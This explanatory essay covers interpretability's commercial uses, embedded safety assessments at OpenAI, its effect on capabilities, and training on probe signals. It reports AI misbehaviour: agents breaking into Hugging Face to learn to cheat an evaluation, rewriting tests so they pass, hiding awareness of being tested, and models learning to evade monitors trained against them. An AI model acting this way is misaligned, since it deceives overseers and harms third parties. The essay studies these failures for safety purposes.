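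Goodfire's example of the danger is an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Most reward hacking is less dramatic. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might rewrite the program's tests so that they pass. Customers don't want this, so a monitor that catches it makes the product better as well as making the agent easier to oversee.

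### Buyers in science, medicine and defence

In science, an explanation of how a model reached its answer can be worth more than the answer. Amodei notes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns it finds are often hard for people to understand, so biologists learn little from them. Interpretability could turn some of those patterns into biological knowledge. Goodfire already offers a version of its product, Silico, for the life sciences, as well as versions for language models and for robotics and vision.

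Interpretability can help developers of medical AI find models that rely on misleading shortcuts. A model might appear to recognise a disease from scans when it is recognising which hospital's scanner took them. It would score well in tests at that hospital and fail elsewhere. Finding the shortcut early would protect patients and keep the developer from selling a faulty product.

The US government has a similar interest. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It argues that this unpredictability makes advanced AI harder to use in defence and national security, where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack.

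The plan shows that the government, a powerful customer, wants more than a good average score. But it aims to use AI in more places, including some of the most dangerous ones. Whether such a programme makes people safer depends on whether officials would accept evidence that a system isn't ready.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face also made interpretability more valuable to OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire as staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches that summer.

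On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its first embedded assessors, outside organisations whose staff work within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists three others, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all of which evaluate AI systems for safety.

Researchers at the startup Goodfire will use its platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

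Debugging and oversight can begin with the same discovery. Suppose Goodfire finds that an OpenAI model has started to track how its answers will be graded, and that this affects its behaviour. An engineer wants to know when this began and how to remove it. An overseer also wants to know whether models already in use have the same fault, why earlier tests missed it, and whether OpenAI has fixed it. If only the engineer learns of the finding, the model may improve without anyone outside the two companies learning how close the faulty version came to release.

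OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks the evaluation needs. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, this can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees.

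OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Goodfire needs Slack less than the others do to study activations. But employees' messages could show whether anyone acted on a warning, which matters much more for oversight than for debugging.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire has unusually many interests to disclose. The Information describes it as Anthropic-backed, so one of OpenAI's main rivals has a stake in the company examining OpenAI's models. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, which could make Goodfire reluctant to offend it. Goodfire sells the kind of tool it is using for the assessment, and a successful collaboration would be good advertising. Its findings may still be right, but these interests give outsiders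 more reason to want the evidence behind them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has kept more financial distance. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab and its staff are accepting no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve participating staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

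Goodfire plans to publish what it learns but leaves much open, while Apollo Research has made a more definite commitment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo promises two reports that set out its conclusions and any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

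Even these terms leave OpenAI with considerable control. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members don't work on the product.

In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers often allow such a delay, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is about a model's hidden aims, because outsiders gain little from secrecy and the company may have replaced the model by the time they read about the problem.

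### Where safety and commercial value separate

Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to make AI safer when its failures hurt them or their customers, so a monitor for reward hacking is a good product. Audits before release can appeal to companies for the same reason. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A company also needs to know this for commercial reasons, because its test results may not predict how the model will behave with customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that AI investigators with these autoencoders outperformed baselines at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, a more hopeful result than most internal tools achieved in AuditBench.

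A company's financial interest begins to diverge from safety when someone else bears the loss. For example, a stricter threshold on a monitor for hacking might stop attacks that do $2 million of damage a month but also block legitimate customers who bring in $500,000 of profit. If the company expects to bear only $100,000 of the damage through lawsuits and lost reputation, it makes more money with the looser threshold. Better interpretability can reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked customers, but the company still chooses how to trade one against the other.

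A customer who can't check an explanation may be as satisfied with a plausible one as with a true one, and plausible explanations are easier to produce. Credit law reduces this problem by requiring lenders to give accurate reasons for their decisions, at least where regulators or courts can test those reasons. In scientific work, the buyer usually wants the truth and can run an experiment to check it, but understanding a DNA model does little directly to protect anyone from a deceptive chatbot.

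The gap between companies' commercial interests and safety is widest for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to gain power, the danger that first drew many safety researchers to interpretability. Until then, the model may be an excellent product, and customers won't complain about it. Finding the fault could prevent a release, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it unless a law, a large customer or its own safety policy requires a search before release.

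## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

Engineers who understand why a system fails can often see how to improve it, so interpretability may speed up progress on capabilities as well as safety. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways this could happen. A finding might improve a model directly or give someone the idea for a better design. Interpretability tools might also let engineers test ideas faster, for example by showing whether a network has learned a concept they are trying to teach it.

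Interpretability research has directly improved capabilities at least once. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what activated the units inside an image classifier. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), they used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. But Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. They thought most advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error. The main exceptions they knew of were two recent papers that drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads.

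Interpretability research can also add risk without making a model more capable. Tools that locate a safeguard can help people remove it from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

### Why a harmless past proves little

This record did little to reassure Hobbhahn and Chan. They thought that interpretability's capability gains were probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, because better tools give better insights for both. If so, interpretability may have done little harm only because its tools weren't yet good enough to help much with either.

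Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought that detecting deception would probably require people to understand language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, since people had found current architectures mostly by guesswork. Nanda agreed that the safety and capability benefits would be correlated, but expected interpretability to be far better on balance than most capabilities work. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that many techniques that make a network easier to understand also make it worse at its task.

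Proportionality alone does not make interpretability harmful. Suppose the added risk *C* is always *k* times the removed risk *R*. Leaving deployment aside, the account from the start becomes

*net effect = R × [(1 − r) − k(1 − c)]*

Better tools increase *R* but don't change whether the bracket is positive or negative. If the field did slightly more good than harm when its tools were weak, it would do much more good than harm once they were strong. But nobody can estimate *k* well from a period when both *R* and *C* were close to zero.

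*k* may also change. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that a few findings account for most of the impact of research, so five harmless publications are poor evidence that a major discovery will be harmless.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* is a 2023 post about one of the architectures that drew on induction heads. One critic argued in the comments that people will mostly use any new insight for capabilities, because making models safe is harder than making them capable and fewer people work on it. The critic took this as a reason to think that *k* is large. Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models capable may add little if there are already many, while a single workable approach to safety could be worth a great deal if there are hardly any. The reply is sound, but it doesn't show how large *k* is, and only actual cases can help with that.

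### Induction heads

The best-documented case began with a discovery about how language models handle repetition. Most of these models are transformers, which rely on attention. For each token, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the ones with the highest weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these heads make "sat" more likely to come next. This takes two steps:

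1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The activations for "sat" then include the information that "cat" came before.
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head finds the token that followed "cat" last time and raises its probability.

The same two steps work for any words, including random ones, so Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't have memorised.

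Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In all those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase, and in that phase the models became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also occurred at that time. Removing the heads from small models took away much of this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability is weaker and mainly correlational.

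*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that induction heads are regular attention heads that learn their mechanism during standard training. Transformers had induction heads before anyone knew about them, so the discovery did not in itself make transformers better. It was useful to people building rival architectures because it gave them a specific ability to test for.

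### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million. State-space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size. For each new token *x*, the model updates its memory *h* by the rule

*h<sub>new</sub> = A h<sub>old</sub> + B x*

where *A* determines what stays in the memory and *B* what goes in. This makes long texts much cheaper, but in 2022 state-space models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

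In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to investigate why state-space models did worse than attention at language modeling. One test required the model to complete a pattern as an induction head does. The other, associative recall, gave the model pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", where the right answer is 2. Existing state-space models did worse than attention on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble remembering what came after a given token and comparing tokens in different parts of a text.

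They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. Leaving out some details, it computes

*output = Q × long(short(K) × V)*

Here *K*, *V* and *Q* are three transformations of the input, *short* is a memory of the last few tokens, and *long* is a memory of the whole text. The multiplications work as gates. When the model reads "2", the short memory still holds "a", so the first gate lets the 2 into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the second gate lets the 2 out. An induction head works in a similar way, using a record of the previous token made by another head.

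Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity:

*perplexity = e<sup>average of −ln p</sup>*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table also gives scores on the induction test, where guessing would score 5%.

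| Architecture | Induction test (% correct) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state-space model) | 35.6 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state-space model) | 6.8 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100 | 20.6 | does not apply |

H3 reduced the perplexity gap between state-space models and transformers from 3.4 points to 0.4. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers had a perplexity one point lower than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and these also had lower perplexity than transformers of similar size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

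*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) built on H3 and described its tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. The tests made associative recall harder by using longer texts and more symbols. With 131,000 tokens, H3 answered correctly 0.6% of the time, while the paper's own design, Hyena, was correct 97.2% of the time.

On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a transformer of the same size. Training the Hyena model took about 18% less computation, which Poli and colleagues round to 20%. A smaller version saved almost no computation. Hyena was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000, but slower on short texts.

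Poli and colleagues also found that the small tests ranked architectures in the same order as real text did. This finding may have been more useful than either design. Testing a two-layer model takes very little compute compared with training a language model, so researchers can reject bad ideas early. This is the third route that Hobbhahn and Chan describe, in which interpretability helps engineers try things faster.

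### Did the designs last?

The 2023 case study of H3 predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan agreed in a reply, writing that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but he knew of none that had persisted as models grew. He cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

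This reply is now weaker in one respect, because descendants of H3 work at very large scale. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined H3's layout with another part of the transformer and used two toy tasks, one of them induction, to identify what state-space models still lacked. Earlier state-space models applied the same *A* and *B* to every token, so they couldn't store information selectively. Mamba's update depends on the current token, which lets it keep relevant information and ignore the rest. A Mamba model with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

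Nvidia has since used Mamba-2, Mamba's second version, in much larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models with only a few attention layers. Most of their layers are Mamba-2 layers or expert layers, which use only a few of their parts for each token. The largest model has 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that it generates text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy.

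Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also replaces full attention in three of every four attention layers with a fixed-size memory called Kimi Delta Attention (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) had found in *Kimi Linear* that a mixture of these layers and full attention outperformed full attention alone under fair comparisons. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 such layers out of 93 in both K3 and its update, K3.1 Pro, which came out in November 2026.

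Kimi (2026) acknowledges that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol at its release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish their models' full architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the best models use similar designs. But K3 shows that these designs can work beyond small models.

It is much less clear that the designs needed interpretability. Kimi Delta Attention is a form of linear attention, an idea that dates from 2020, two years before Olsson and colleagues' paper. H3 also drew on linear attention, so Kimi K3 may derive more from that shared source than from H3. The toy tasks also have a longer history. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, and Gu and Dao adapted their other task from one published the same year.

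H3's own results give another reason for doubt. Gated State Spaces did hardly better than chance on the induction test, but with two attention layers added, its perplexity fell to 19.8, only 0.2 points behind H3 with the same addition. It therefore achieved four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's improvement over the transformer, even though it could barely do induction by itself. The attention layers could presumably do the recall that the rest of the model couldn't. Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 also keep some layers that can access earlier tokens directly, so they may depend less on the ability that induction heads inspired.

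Interpretability research still deserves some credit. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, describes H3 as the first of these models to close most of the gap with attention, and notes that its designers identified specific failures rather than a general weakness. The survey also traces later fast software for these models to FlashConv, which Fu and colleagues wrote for H3 without drawing on induction-head research. Research on induction heads probably helped a group already improving state-space models find its next step sooner, though others might well have found it anyway by trying the older recall tests.

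### Attention sinks and Chinchilla

Potts thinks interpretability has led to many other improvements that people overlook. One of his examples is attention sinks. An attention head's weights on earlier tokens have to add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Researchers who examined these weights found that many heads put the spare weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens were.

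This explained why models' output deteriorated sharply when developers tried to save memory in long conversations by discarding the oldest tokens. The discarded tokens included the ones that absorbed the spare weight. Keeping the first few tokens fixed the problem without retraining. OpenAI later built a learned version of a sink into gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025.

Attention sinks are in one way a stronger example than H3, because looking inside the model led so directly to a fix. They are also a clear case of interpretability, although the researchers didn't need sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing. Potts himself says that studies of this kind may be ad hoc and rely on intuition, unlike the more structured analysis prominent in the field.

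Potts's broad definition also covers research on positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of the tokens. He says that careful study of transformers led to better encodings, which helped models handle much longer texts. He uses this case to answer the Bitter Lesson, arguing that a better encoding doesn't build in human knowledge about language and that more computing power alone would not have fixed the old one. This improvement may not be permanent, since Raschka notes that Kimi K3 has no positional encodings.

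Some critics of interpretability go further and include Chinchilla, a 2022 result from DeepMind. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. It concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. The Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, took about as much computation to train as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, and outperformed it.

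The Chinchilla result was a major advance, but it didn't come from interpretability research. The researchers compared training budgets with prediction errors and didn't need to know what happened inside the models. If Chinchilla counts as interpretability, so does almost any careful experiment on AI, and the claim that interpretability speeds up capabilities becomes true by definition. That claim would then give nobody a reason to stop looking for features or circuits.

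### How large are the gains?

Apart from experiments with rewards taken from internal features, the hybrid architectures are the clearest cases from 2025 and 2026 of interpretability research making AI systems more capable. Kimi K3 gives some idea of how their gains compare with ordinary progress. Kimi estimates that K3 converts computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. That figure includes the combined effects of Kimi Delta Attention, a new way of connecting layers, sparser expert layers, and better training methods and data.

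Hyena's saving of 18% is equivalent to a 1.21-fold gain in efficiency. If Kimi's progress was steady over the year, a gain of that size would take

*12 × ln 1.21 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 months*

So Hyena's saving would have equalled at most about two and a half months of one company's progress. Even that estimate is too generous, because it assumes that the full saving would have held at the largest scale and that it came entirely from interpretability research.

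The calculation may also understate the effect because it covers only the cost of training on existing text. Hybrid models save most when generating text, and developers now train models partly by having them produce long attempts at difficult tasks. Faster generation reduces the cost of this training as well as the cost of running the finished model. This makes Nemotron 3 Ultra's fivefold advantage important, but Nvidia combined Mamba layers with several other changes to achieve it, and interpretability contributed only slightly to Mamba.

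Public cases also give an incomplete picture. If a company used its knowledge of a model's circuits to train the next one more efficiently, it would have good reason to keep the method secret. The small number of published examples is evidence against a large effect, but this incentive for secrecy makes that evidence weaker.

### Influence that no paper records

Interpretability may also have changed how engineers think. People who believe this effect is large often point to Chris Olah, whose explanations of neural networks reached a huge number of researchers. His work may have helped the people who build AI in the same way a good linear algebra textbook probably helps a researcher, by improving their work in many small ways, even though nobody can name a result that depended on the book.

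Sceptics reply that interpretability's influence on capabilities is easy to exaggerate because it is hard to trace. Some people who work on AI think the most useful intuitions came from other sources, such as training many models and observing the results. Detailed understanding of networks has also been a rather poor guide to improving them so far, compared with trial and error.

Hobbhahn and Chan's history is consistent with either view. They credit most advances to trial and error combined with high-level insights, and an engineer might get such an insight from interpretability research without citing it. Comparing companies wouldn't settle the matter, because those with the largest interpretability teams may also have more money, more computing power and better engineers.

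A rough calculation suggests the effect is probably not enormous. Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as people, and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Adding 10% more researchers who worked only on capabilities might speed up progress by about 3%. The same number of safety researchers might speed it up by less than 1%, even if they ignored side effects, because they are trying to do something else, and only some of them work on interpretability. But this reasoning assumes that interpretability researchers' contributions are close to average, and a single idea as important as the transformer would make the estimate far too low.

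Diffuse influence can also help safety. Treating concepts as directions in a model's activations has helped people build probes for harmful intent, and it made possible the steering experiment that showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% result was false. If interpretability has improved engineers' intuitions, it has probably also improved those of safety researchers, who spend more time reading about it.

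## What happens when interpretability is used to train models?

The monitors described so far only observe a model, but a company can also train the model to get better scores from them. Interpretability's product value conflicts most sharply with its safety value when a company does this. Better scores may mean that the model is behaving better or that it is misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone.

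The architectures inspired by induction heads could add risk by speeding up AI progress. Training on internal signals could also damage the tools that people hope to use to find dangerous models.

### Turning a probe into a reward

The best-documented example is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to try to reduce hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and updates to the model make high-scoring attempts more likely. Rewards are easy to assign in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but scoring a long answer about medicine or law takes more work because someone has to look up every claim.

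Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards, replaces most of those lookups with probes. The model was Google's Gemma 3 12B, which anyone can download.

1. Gemma answered about 20,000 questions several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out five million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It found 23% of them unsupported.
2. The researchers used these labels to train two monitoring probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.
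3. When that probability reaches 70%, the system shows Gemma the claim again in a separate conversation. Gemma can stand by it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the reply, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the reply. Their score becomes the reward, provided that the reply is readable and specific.
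5. The training algorithm updates Gemma, but not the frozen copy, and the cycle begins again.

Training ran for 360 updates and used roughly 12 million replies. Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000.

| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma, with the monitor and its corrections inserted in the answer | about 31% |
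| Trained Gemma, without corrections | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, with the best of 32 corrections inserted in the answer | 58% |

Training accounts for only part of the 58% improvement. Before any corrections, the trained model made about 15.8 false claims per answer instead of 17.5, while making almost as many claims in total. That contributed 10 points. Another 13 came from the corrections. The largest share, 35 points, came from inserting each correction while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original Gemma got much of this benefit too, so a company could get more than half of the improvement without training on the probes.

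Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with asking Gemma to grade its own replies from 1 to 10. When each method chose the best of 256 replies, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations contained information about reply quality that was missing from its grades.

Training also taught Gemma to back down when the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, which happened about once per answer. The original Gemma stood by such claims between 29% and 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because the rules gave no reward for standing by a claim. The 58% figure already accounts for this damage, but the case illustrates how closely a model can follow a reward that only approximates what its developers want.

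### Did the probes still work?

An internal signal can look much better after training without any real improvement. The number to watch is the misbehaviour that the probe misses:

*missed misbehaviour = rate of misbehaviour × (1 − share the probe catches)*

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks and a probe catches 80% of the cheating. The probe flags 16% of tasks and misses cheating on another 4%. After training, the model cheats on only 5% of tasks, but the probe catches just 20% of that cheating, so it flags 1% of tasks and still misses 4%. A company that relied on the probe would report that cheating had fallen by 94%, although undetected cheating had not fallen at all.

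This did not happen to Gemma. The two monitoring probes, which were never used for reward, caught about 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. Because the trained model made fewer false claims, the number the probes missed still fell, from about 6.6 per answer to 6.2. The reward probes also selected equally good replies whether the researchers ran those probes on the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's.

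This is good evidence about one medium-sized model and one fault. Hallucination is a fairly easy case because a model that gets a date wrong usually has no goal that concealment would help it achieve. Prasad and colleagues also concede that more training might change the result.

### Tracing bad behaviour to the training data

Developers can also use the same kind of internal evidence to examine data before training on it. Many of them finish training a model on preference data, which pairs a preferred response to each prompt with a rejected one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried to predict what a model would learn from such data in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). The study, which Goodfire published in June, used Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes its data, training recipes and intermediate models, so the researchers could change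 one part of the process and measure the effect.

Before preference training, the researchers ran both responses in each pair through the model and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. If a feature is more active in the preferred responses, training will probably strengthen it. Preferred responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many features look important, so the researchers compared each group of similar examples with the rest of the data. They could then trace a predicted change back to the pairs responsible.

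Across the whole dataset, the predictions had an R² of 0.9 with the changes that training produced, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For behaviour on particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58.

In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, preference training improved the models' general performance but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers traced part of this to training pairs in which the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. After training on such pairs, a model tried to help a user who claimed to be writing a thriller describe an illegal handgun conversion. Goodfire reports that a model trained on the repaired data refused and kept a similar gain in performance.

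The method also found a group of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Training had made the model write these stories enthusiastically, which probably no one would have thought to test for. This supports the DeepMind team's view that autoencoders work best for finding things nobody was looking for. Fixing the faults was harder, and Goodfire only partly removed two others, the model's habits of inventing web links on sensitive topics and flattering users who proposed nonsensical physics.

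Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tested a simpler approach on an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between harmful answers and refusals, then ranked 378,000 training examples by how closely they matched that difference. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining cut harmful responses by 63% without hurting performance on the tests they ran. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those examples instead cut harmful responses by 78%, but slightly hurt performance in mathematics. Ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $500 to have a language model judge each pair, although the language model did better when the researchers removed only a few examples.

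Goodfire is building these techniques into a product called Silico. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, describes Silico as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. Customers can use Silico to see what a dataset is likely to teach a model, then change the data or the training.

### Why editing data puts less pressure on the signal

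A developer who filters data uses a probe to score each example once, on a model that hasn't yet trained on it, so nothing the model does can change the score. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new replies, and each update favours the ones that scored best. If one reply in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the probe, training on millions of replies may find the exploit and reinforce it.

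Filtering training data with a probe can still make the probe less reliable. The filter removes the bad examples that the probe detects and leaves the ones it misses, so a model trained on the remaining data may learn the behaviour mainly in forms that the same probe can't detect. The risk grows if the developer tests the trained model with the probe, then edits the data and retrains until the probe no longer flags a problem. The probe is then no longer an independent test of the model, because the developer has chosen the data to pass it.

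Nor do Bhalla and colleagues confine themselves to filtering. One of their other methods subtracts a feature's score directly from the reward:

*new reward = old reward − λ × feature score*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced unwanted habits such as excessive formatting, often more reliably than other methods, but it puts the internal signal back into the quantity that training optimises.

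### The most forbidden technique

In 2025 Mowshowitz popularised the name "the most forbidden technique" for training an AI on interpretability signals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes his rule, which is to train only on the model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on what a tool reveals about that process. His reason is that people need the tool to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made the same argument in 2022, writing that penalising detectable bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

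This worry has some empirical support. Models trained against a monitor have sometimes learned to hide what it is meant to detect, though *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training against a deception detector can also result in an honest model.

A standard formula that Bhalla and colleagues use helps to explain why both can happen. If training reaches its optimum, then

*new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e<sup>reward / β</sup>*

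where ∝ means "is proportional to", and a smaller β allows training to move the model further from its starting point. Suppose that honest corrections score 0.90 on a probe, while a certain kind of false correction fools it and scores 0.95. At first the model produces the honest kind 100 times as often. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the relative frequency of the false kind by e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.6, and honest corrections remain about 60 times as common. With β at 0.01 the multiplier is e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, and false corrections become more common than honest ones. The same small flaw does little harm under light training and ruins the result under heavy training.

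The objection is therefore compatible with Gemma's good result and with the possibility that a developer could use the method safely by stopping early, if anyone could tell in advance when to stop.

### Nanda's case against a ban

Nanda thinks people should study the use of model internals in training before they decide whether to forbid it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for the behaviour developers want. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why this should be acceptable for a model's outputs but not for its internals. Some goals may be easier to specify with internals, such as training a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it knows it is being watched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an example, a few months earlier, of why that might be useful.

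He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he regarded the internal evidence in Anthropic's published safety reports as experimental.

He worries less when developers train a model with a frozen probe than when they retrain the probe every 100 steps or so. With a frozen probe, the model may move the relevant information elsewhere in its activations, but developers can probably train a new probe to find it afterwards. If they keep retraining the probe during training and the model keeps evading it, they may eventually produce a model whose activations no simple probe can read.

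Nanda also guesses that purely commercial uses would damage auditing less than safety uses would. Training a model to be honest by penalising signs of dishonesty acts on the signals that reveal deception, while training it to write tidier code needn't affect them. If he is right, interpretability's commercial value conflicts most with its safety value when a company is trying to make its product safer.

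One critic in the comments replied that the objection depends on having an independent detector, and that a model's internals are the last place left to look for one. If developers train on a model's behaviour, people can still examine its chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable, its activations. Once developers have trained on the activations too, training may have influenced everything people could check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that a more powerful probe might still work where a simple one fails.

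### Keeping a check outside training

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath proposes using that variety deliberately, by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run on every example. A final test happens once, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length or language models that answer questions about its activations.

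The plan works only if the tools used for training and the tools used for testing fail for different reasons. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If a model learned to represent deception in a way that breaks this assumption, both sets of tools might miss it. He is more optimistic about language models that read activations, because they can recognise more complicated patterns.

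Another protection is to have the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can then change its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (October 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a system that looks up documents before answering. The method rewards AI agents using signals from attention heads and keeps the scoring model fixed during training.

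This blocks one route to concealment, but a model might still write a false correction that looks true to the frozen copy, and training would reinforce it. The 2026 defence of such training discusses a different design, in which rewards update a system's desires but not the beliefs that an interpretability tool reads. Its author agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, which have no such separation, but thinks this design deserves study. A later correction to the post notes that even with this design, if the system happens on a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will make that plan more frequent.

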